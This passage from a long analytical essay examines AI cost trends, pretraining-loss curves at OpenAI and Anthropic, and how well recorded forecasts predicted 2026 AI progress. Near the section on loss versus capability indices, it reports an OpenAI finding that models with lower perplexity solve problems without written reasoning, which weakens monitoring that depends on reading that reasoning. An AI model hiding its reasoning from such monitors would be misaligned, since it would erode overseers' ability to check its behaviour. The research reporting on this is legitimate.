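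If Sonnet cost $30 million and the gap was nine months, V3 was somewhere between on trend and about ten months ahead, depending on which defensible combination of rate and allowance is used. Amodei was therefore too confident in describing its cost as "on-trend at best". He was right that V3 did not overturn the economics of training, which would have required a saving many times larger than any of these combinations implies.

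Prices provide a check that does not depend on Anthropic's accounts. Epoch AI's curve for the price of matching Sonnet on GPQA Diamond gives $0.41 per million tokens on V3's release date, and V3 cost $0.48. But the curve is based on only four models, including V3 itself and a later one from Google. A line through the two earlier models gives $0.82, which puts V3 a little under two months ahead of the trend. For matching GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, a line through the three earlier models gives $1.06, which puts V3 about three months ahead. Lines through so few points are fragile, but they suggest that V3's low price arrived only slightly earlier than the trend predicted.

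### Was it predictable that a Chinese company would be first?

A cost curve predicts roughly when somebody will reach a given cost, but not who, so V3 could have an expected cost and still be surprising because of who made it. Amodei thought the cost was expected, but wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate such a reduction, which he considered geopolitically significant.

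DeepSeek had already looked like a strong candidate. It had tested V3's main design ideas in DeepSeek-V2. In September 2024, a related model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, matched GPT-4 Turbo on a mathematics benchmark for $0.18 per million tokens, then the lowest price in Epoch AI's data. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a 2024 article, listed DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $30 and $60 for GPT-4, but ranked it only 19th. People who followed prices knew that DeepSeek was cheap, but had less reason to expect it to come so close to the best American models.

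A careful forecaster might have given DeepSeek, say, a one-in-five chance of being first, which would make the result unlikely but not shocking. Amodei rejected one reason for expecting a Chinese company in particular, that American chip limits had forced DeepSeek to be efficient. He thought DeepSeek had too many chips for the limits to be the main cause.

DeepSeek may also not have been first. Google took the price record on that mathematics benchmark less than two weeks after DeepSeek had set it. Two weeks before V3 came out, Phi 4 could already answer science questions at GPT-4o's level at a lower price than V3's. American companies rarely published their training costs, so DeepSeek may have been the first to announce a cheap training run without being the first to complete one.

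### Newer estimates of the price decline

Someone judging a release in 2026 has better data than Amodei had. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out scores close to 0% and 100%. The term with β₁ accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes over time. The annual decline is e^(−β₂).

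Among models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, there were so few models that the interval was wide enough to include the possibility of no decline.

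These rates are much lower than most of Epoch AI's, partly because Gundlach and colleagues count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. The rates also depend on which models they include. When they included every model instead of only those with the best value for money, the decline on GPQA Diamond was 3.8-fold. For freely downloadable models alone, it was 1.2-fold, and the interval again included no decline.

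Competition explains part of the fall in prices. Many companies can run a downloadable model, which leaves little room for large profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treated the price decline for the best-value downloadable models as mostly technical. After dividing out the decline in hardware costs, they attributed the remaining fall, about threefold each year, to better methods.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Customers who always buy the newest model therefore pay more each year, even though the price of last year's quality falls sharply.

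*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found slower declines because it tracked token prices within price classes. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, or fell 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. The models in each class also keep getting better, so these figures understate how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls.

### Training efficiency has no single rate

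The rate in Amodei's formula is for training, and newer research casts doubt on using a single annual number for it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a function f to describe the gain from a new method. If the old method uses an amount of computation C, the new one matches its results with C / f(C). Analysts usually treat f as a constant, which means that a method that halves the computation needed for a small training run also halves it for a large one.

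Gundlach and colleagues found that this was wrong for the most important improvement, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimated by extrapolation that the switch reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023 training runs. Most other improvements reduced it by less than a factor of 2 at any scale.

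In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold, or 2.83-fold a year. In the newer estimate, 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes whose benefits depended on scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the totals depend on extrapolating to much larger models.

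The rate also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose a company trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers and changes nothing else. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers increases with scale, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

DeepSeek and Anthropic had both adopted transformers long before, so the gain from transformers was already in Sonnet and could not make V3 any cheaper by comparison. The average rate for 2012 to 2023 includes that gain, so it is weak evidence about what a good engineering team could save in nine months of 2024.

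Better data may matter more than better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using the best public designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale tested, better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

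If that split holds for large models, headline training costs omit much of the work that makes training cheap. DeepSeek's $5.6 million, for instance, excludes its experiments on data. But Patel and Han warned that careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones. They also thought better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that Patel and Han's measure does not capture.

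Companies' own estimates may be higher. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year and uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate its gain. In the example, a company's 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and matching it with 2025 methods would take 10^26, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. But if the company used its 2026 methods for a run the size of its 2025 one, 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

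A cost curve measures how little it costs to reach an old level of performance with new methods, so the smaller figure is closer to the right one. Davidson thinks the difference is probably small in practice, because companies compare their methods every few months. If costs are really falling by a factor of about 10 a year in 2026, a company could match a nine-month-old model for less than a fifth of the cost and still be on trend. But that rate cannot be used to judge V3, because nobody knew it in December 2024.

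### Gemini 4 Neon at half the cost

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It scored 59 as a coding agent and cost $6.86 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $12.61 per task, 1.8 times Neon's cost, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47, 2.3 times Neon's cost.

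Fable 5.2 was nine days old. If the cost of a fixed score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, nine days should bring a saving of about 4% to 6%. Applying this rate mechanically puts Neon four to six months ahead of trend, but most of that apparent lead could be the difference between two companies' prices on the same day. A cost curve has to start from the cheapest model at a given level, and Fable 5.2 was expensive.

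Models with similar scores often differ widely in cost per task, so a twofold saving is not remarkable. Earlier in 2026, xAI's Grok 4.5 matched GPT-5.5 as a coding agent and cost $2.49 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost about 3 cents per task on the Intelligence Index when models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much.

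A comparison with Google's previous model avoids some of these problems. Gemini 4 Carbon came out three weeks before Neon, and Neon at a lower effort setting matched Carbon's score on the Intelligence Index for less than half the usual cost per task. On trend, the cost would have fallen by about 9% to 12% in those three weeks, so Neon was at least three months ahead of a curve that starts from Carbon. But Carbon may not have been the cheapest model at that level either.

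At its highest effort setting, Neon scored one point more than Carbon and cost 17% less per task, although it used about 15% more output tokens. Artificial Analysis attributed the whole saving to Google's 25% cut in token prices. The price alone does not show whether Google made the model cheaper to run or accepted a lower profit to win customers from Anthropic.

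## Pretraining loss: what developers could foresee

Pretraining loss follows such a regular pattern that a developer can estimate a large model's loss before training it. Outsiders can compare a model's score or price with a trend only after the company announces the model. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly kept their loss figures private until late 2026, when each published a curve for its own models. OpenAI's loss fell far faster in 2026 than in previous years, but the capability indices that outsiders follow rose at their usual pace.

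### How a developer predicts loss

Loss is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

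When a developer trains larger and larger models with the same methods, loss typically falls along a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b).

Here C is training compute, a and b are positive constants, and L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain after unlimited training because text is never fully predictable. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives ln(L − L∞) = ln a − b × ln C, which is a straight line. The developer trains a series of small models, fits the line to their results to estimate a and b, and extends it to the compute of the planned run.

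Suppose four small models use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute and reach losses of 1.300, 1.135, 1.005 and 0.901. These invented numbers fit a floor of 0.5, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. For a run with 10,000 times more compute than the largest, the formula gives a loss of 0.66. Someone who ignored the floor and fitted a pure power law to the two largest models would predict 0.58. A long extrapolation therefore depends heavily on estimating the floor correctly.

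According to the GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 by fitting the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them saying that this code was still the company's best held-out text. The code has never been on the internet, so a model cannot score well by memorising it.

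### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In the same notes, an OpenAI employee says that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". This describes the forecasters' problem fairly well, since a developer can predict its next model's loss to within a percent or so and still not know what the model will be able to do.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, argued that smooth scaling laws encourage companies to invest, since a bigger budget reliably lowers the loss, but that the abilities that come with a lower loss can surprise even the developer. In one of their examples, three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. Some of that suddenness comes from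 all-or-nothing scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued, but a developer looking only at the loss would not have known when to expect a model that could add three-digit numbers.

The GPT-4 report has examples of both kinds. OpenAI successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. This worked because the small models already solved some of the problems occasionally, which gave OpenAI a rate to extrapolate. Extrapolation would not have worked on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

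### OpenAI's thirteen models

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's main models since GPT-3.5. He wanted AI companies to agree on common limits based partly on this measure. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news article, reproduces the values below, which are all for held-out code from inside OpenAI. Two models in the same row have the same value.

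| Date | Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
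| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 |

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted a line with one bend to the thirteen public entries, leaving out the internal model. The fit was best with the bend at February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

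The factor of seven is less certain than the change itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The estimate is sensitive to GPT-3.5, because three-quarters of the fall between March 2022 and December 2025 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without GPT-3.5, a line through the other models up to GPT-5.2 falls by only about 0.010 a year, which would make the acceleration roughly fifteenfold.

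A prediction interval shows when someone with OpenAI's private figures, but no knowledge of its plans, could have noticed the change. A line fitted to the first eight entries, with December 2025 as the information date, predicts 0.856 for November 2026, with a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.92. GPT-6.2 Astra is well outside that interval and more than four years ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were inside the intervals for their dates, and the first model to fall outside was GPT-6 Astra in September, seven months after the bend METR found in hindsight.

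### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

A company that simply increases its budget tenfold every year should see its loss fall by less each year. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in compute removes 21% of the loss above the floor, so the first increase lowers the loss by 0.165 but the seventh lowers it by only 0.041.

Better methods have much the same effect as more computation, so analysts often combine the two as effective compute, the amount that the old methods would have needed to reach the same loss. If g is the yearly growth of its logarithm, then

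annual fall in loss = b × g × (L − L∞).

OpenAI's average loss was about 0.91 before the bend and 0.82 after it. With an assumed floor of 0.5, the last term shrank from 0.41 to 0.32. The annual fall still became 7.1 times larger, so g had to grow by a factor of 7.1 × 0.41 / 0.32, or about 9.

That is believable only if OpenAI's effective compute had been growing slowly before the bend. If it had been growing by 30% a year, the formula would require about 11-fold growth a year afterwards, which a company could achieve with larger runs and better methods. If it had been tripling every year, the formula would require about 22,000-fold growth a year, which is absurd. Anyone who accepts the formula therefore has to explain why growth was so slow before the bend, as well as why it then sped up.

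The table shows the slow start. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception because it was a larger model, and OpenAI took another year to release one that did better on this measure.

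### Delayed gains or faster research

The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought that OpenAI had released about two years of delayed improvements at once. gw took it as widely known that the company had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used computing power that had kept growing to train a few larger models in quick succession.

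gw inferred that five to six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is at least possible given outside estimates that a company's largest runs take three to four months. gw did not claim to be certain, but called this the null hypothesis to beat and criticised METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

A rough calculation supports gw. If effective compute had kept growing after March 2023 at the pace implied by the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the scaling law would give a loss by November 2026 of 0.69 with a floor of zero, 0.73 with a floor of 0.5, and 0.77 with a floor of 0.7. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and the internal model 0.732. The stall and the rapid fall may have roughly cancelled out, leaving OpenAI about where steady progress would have put it. But two models are very weak evidence of a trend, and the pace between them may have been unusual.

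Individual releases fit this account less well. The largest drop in loss came between July and September, when GPT-6 Astra lowered it by 0.045, slightly more than the total drop of 0.040 between December and April. If two years of gains had arrived with Spud, the largest drop should have come in the spring. Successive scale-ups could explain the later timing, but so could accelerating research.

In a footnote that 日本時事新聞 reported, OpenAI's Pachocki attributed most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part of it to automation. He also said that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. When OpenAI asked its pretraining staff which ideas had mattered for GPT-6 Astra, every idea they named had come from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,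 and some credited Codex with an important insight.

If those answers are accurate, AI cannot have caused the bend in February, though it may have begun to contribute by the autumn. But the answers come from employees describing their own work, and people tend to remember their own ideas better than the hundreds of small experiments a coding agent ran for them.

The bend could also be partly an effect of the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord had this worry and that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out code sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. If OpenAI's own models helped write some of that code, later models might predict it better simply because they write in a similar style.

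OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with GPT-4o also complicates loss comparisons. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's average loss per token rises by about 3%. Unless OpenAI corrected for it, a change of that size would have hidden a real improvement in 2024. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

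### Data that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about figures that OpenAI probably has but has not published:

| Explanation | Small test runs using each year's methods | Loss on other unseen text | Loss in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed research, then larger runs | Steady gains through 2024 and 2025 | Similar bend | Fall slows as the backlog runs out |
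| Larger runs alone | Little gain | Similar bend | Fall follows the budget |
| AI speeding up research | Faster gains from 2026 | Similar bend | Fall stays fast or gets faster |
| Measurement effect | Little gain | Little or no bend | No clear prediction |

The most useful addition would be each model's training compute. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same loss-compute curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs explain the lower loss. If they lie below it, better methods or data must have helped, and the distance from the curve shows how much.

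OpenAI could do its small test runs the way Patel and Han did. They had to compare their models by benchmark scores because changing the training data can make loss on a fixed text misleading. OpenAI's curve has the same problem, since a company that puts more code into its training mix will lower its loss on code even if the model improves less on everything else. Small runs could also miss a backlog of the scale-dependent improvements that Davidson discusses, because these help only in large runs.

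In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test set for comparing companies. But they warn that a company can manipulate the measure. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Companies have little reason to do this now. If they adopted the limits that Pachocki proposed, some would gain from making their loss look worse than it is, and the loss curve would become a poorer baseline for judging later models.

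### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer and was lead author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws for language models widely known. The article calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

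METR then updated its analysis, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thought the difference might be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies used different test texts, so nobody can tell from the curves which has the better base model.

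This comparison favours gw's account a little, because Anthropic had not stalled, so it had less to catch up on, and it showed a weaker acceleration. But Anthropic's loss apparently also began falling faster, which a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain. METR had separately estimated that Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index were rising almost twice as fast as before, so something besides OpenAI's recovery probably contributed to the acceleration in 2026.

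### Why loss and capability indices disagree

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's current estimates are about 129 and 147. Either way, the difference is well over a year of progress at the pace of the reasoning models, and a forecaster with only the loss curve would have predicted almost none of it. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise wrote that, across the industry, large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved capabilities while hardly changing loss.

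The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster but METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. If a better base model makes a better finished model, the indices should have started rising faster too.

On 5 December METR researchers suggested a reason, in a note that Techkoll summarised. A model's benchmark results depend on how well it predicts the next token and how well it uses many output tokens, for example by working through a problem in steps. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so its scores reflect both skills. Between 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's models improved mainly in using output tokens, and in 2026 the base models caught up.

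The 2024 half of this explanation has good support. The acceleration that nostalgebraist attributed to OpenAI came while the company's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including more reinforcement learning, more computation when models answer, and models writing out their reasoning. All of these help a model make better use of its output.

The 2026 half requires a coincidence, because gains from reasoning must have slowed at roughly the right time and by roughly the right amount to keep the index on a straight line while pretraining sped up. That might happen if OpenAI moved people and chips from reasoning training to pretraining, but the note mentions this only as a possibility.

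There are other reasons a break might not show. The ECI's units are partly arbitrary, so a constant number of points a year need not mean constant improvement. Epoch AI also fitted its ECI trend only to data up to 1 September, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and it takes several releases to tell a trend break from a jump or noise. METR had later models to look at, but perhaps too few to do this.

METR's explanation can be tested on problems that models must answer without writing out any reasoning. If it is right, scores on such tests should follow loss more closely than the ECI does, with little progress in 2024 and 2025 and rapid progress in 2026. OpenAI has already found something close to this. In its research from 10 November, as described by 日本時事新聞, models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without written reasoning. The finding worried OpenAI because it monitors its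 models partly by reading that reasoning.

### What insiders and outsiders could have predicted

Once OpenAI had chosen the methods and budget for GPT-6.2 Astra, its staff could presumably have estimated the loss months before the release. They also knew when the run would finish and whether it was going well. The statistically unexpected result in METR's chart therefore probably did not surprise them.

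Developers' advantage is limited because a scaling law describes one set of methods. They can use it to predict the loss of a planned run, but not when researchers will solve the problems holding back the next one. If gw is right that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, its staff in early 2024 would probably have predicted lower losses than the company's next models achieved.

Developers could also infer little about particular abilities from the loss. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved mathematics problems, and that breakthroughs began to come one after another once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He reported that threshold after the breakthroughs had begun. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

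Pachocki expects the next stage, at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, to bring even more transformative abilities, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. The date is easier to estimate. OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027 at METR's faster rate, but would take almost three years at the rate before the bend.

Outsiders had release dates, prices and benchmark scores, which were enough to extend the ECI trend. That extension worked reasonably well in 2026 because the trend's slope did not change. Outsiders could not have used OpenAI's earlier losses to predict the fall in loss, since those were secret too. Their best evidence was indirect, such as Brockman's description of Spud and reports that OpenAI had neglected pretraining. A careful reader could have concluded in the spring that better base models were coming, but not how much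 better.

A few outsiders now see more than that. Nathan Calvin, another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains loss figures like OpenAI's, though he has no private information. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. That assessment would help show how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration its staff had expected.

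## Forecasts recorded before the release

A dated forecast with a clearly defined question and a stated probability is better evidence of what people expected from a release than a trend line, which shows only what they could have expected. Several groups have collected such forecasts about AI since 2022, and many of the questions now have answers.

### Percentiles, coverage and surprisal

Forecasters usually express uncertainty about a number by giving percentiles. If someone's 80th percentile for a benchmark score is 60%, they think there is a 20% chance of a higher score. The simplest measure of surprise is the percentile at which the outcome fell. An outcome at the 55th percentile is unremarkable, but one above the 99th is very surprising.

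It takes a series of outcomes to show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the truth 80% of the time. If only five out of ten such ranges do, the forecaster was probably overconfident, because someone with accurate ranges would do that badly only about 3% of the time. The 3% figure assumes that the ten questions are independent, but questions about AI usually aren't, because unexpectedly fast progress pushes many outcomes out of their ranges at once.

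Surprisal turns a single probability into an amount of surprise:

surprisal = −log₂(p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The unit is the bit, and each bit is as surprising as one more coin landing heads in a row. An event with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with 10% has 3.3 bits, and one with 1% has 6.6 bits. Any exact score is very unlikely, so for scores p has to refer to a range, such as "at least 94%".

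Average surprisal over many forecasts also works as a scoring rule, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely has an expected surprisal of 0.88 bits if they say 70%, but 1.10 bits if they say 90%, because the exaggeration adds more surprisal when the event doesn't happen than it removes when the event does.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides real numbers. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

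| Result | Experts | Surprisal | Superforecasters | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

The superforecasters' surprisals add up to 15 bits, which would make the four results together a 1-in-32,000 event if they were independent. But language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four results, so the superforecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

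### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One was for the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by then. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, and the 20th percentile was 15 hours. At the 80th percentile, Cotra expected a time horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, but probably about 40 hours in reality.

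The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median because horizons might have started doubling faster. METR had earlier estimated that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. At that rate, the record set by Opus 4.5 would grow to about 26 hours by the end of 2026. At METR's revised estimate of 131 days, it would grow to about 40 hours. Cotra's forecast therefore gave only about a 20% chance that progress would match or beat the faster trend.

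Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. Cotra based this guess on the 12-hour estimate and on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents had completed a few very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

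Cotra's three percentiles do not include a probability for more than 100 hours, but a fitted curve can supply one. The curve used here is a lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the horizon follows a normal distribution. This is an outside assumption and not part of Cotra's forecast. With the median at 24 hours, the best match to the other two percentiles is a standard deviation of 0.58 in natural logarithms. Then

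P(more than 100 hours) = P(Z > (ln 100 − ln 24) / 0.58) = P(Z > 2.45) ≈ 0.7%,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The surprisal is about 7 bits, for an outcome that Cotra considered likely only a month later.

Such a large revision should be rare. If someone's probabilities are consistent and they now give an outcome a 0.7% chance, the chance that they will ever consider it at least 50% likely is no more than 0.7 / 50, or 1.4%. If it were higher, they would expect their estimate to rise on average and should already have raised it.

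Cotra's beliefs were probably more consistent than the curve suggests. In the January post, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Systems capable of that could presumably complete 100-hour software tasks, so Cotra must have put the probability of such long horizons far above 0.7%. If that probability was 10%, the surprisal was 3.3 bits and the chance of such a revision was up to 20%. Three percentiles near the middle of a forecast give little information about its extremes, where most disputes about surprise take place.

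The revision may also have gone too far. To get from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 100, horizons had to double about every three and a half months, and the 12-hour estimate was itself very uncertain. In November, METR used a new task suite to estimate the horizons of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a human work week, or roughly 40 hours, on tasks with checkable answers. Cotra's 80th percentile in January was also 40 hours, although the tasks are different and the year is not over.

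### The AI Digest survey

The forecasters in AI Digest's survey did well on most benchmarks for 2025. The table shows the scores they were given as a starting point, their median forecasts and the results, as Epoch AI reported them:

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
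| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong human solution. The forecast was nearly perfect, but this is partly luck because the result comes from only five of the seven tasks.

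The FrontierMath forecast was the best, but its overall median of 40% combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the announcement came partway through. The median among people who answered before it was below the 24% that o3 then scored, so their forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024. People who answered later gave much higher numbers, so the overall median depends on how many people answered early.

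Some of the errors came from outdated starting points. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with o1. A rough correction is to add the improvement forecasters expected, measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to the right starting point. They expected a rise from 35% to 62%, which is a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. The same gain from 45% leads to 71%, which removes almost half the error.

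The same happened with revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have meant about $22 billion from the higher starting figure. Revenue grew by a factor of almost 5, so most of the shortfall came from underestimating growth.

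SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark where the median forecast was too high. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, which may have misled some forecasters, because that result allowed five attempts per problem, according to AI Digest. The best score under the survey's rules was 62%. Epoch AI found the overshoot slightly puzzling. It notes that some forecasters also expected scores to rise quickly because many developers focus on this benchmark, or expected it to saturate soon.

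Respondents found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. They also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

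### Experts, superforecasters and the public

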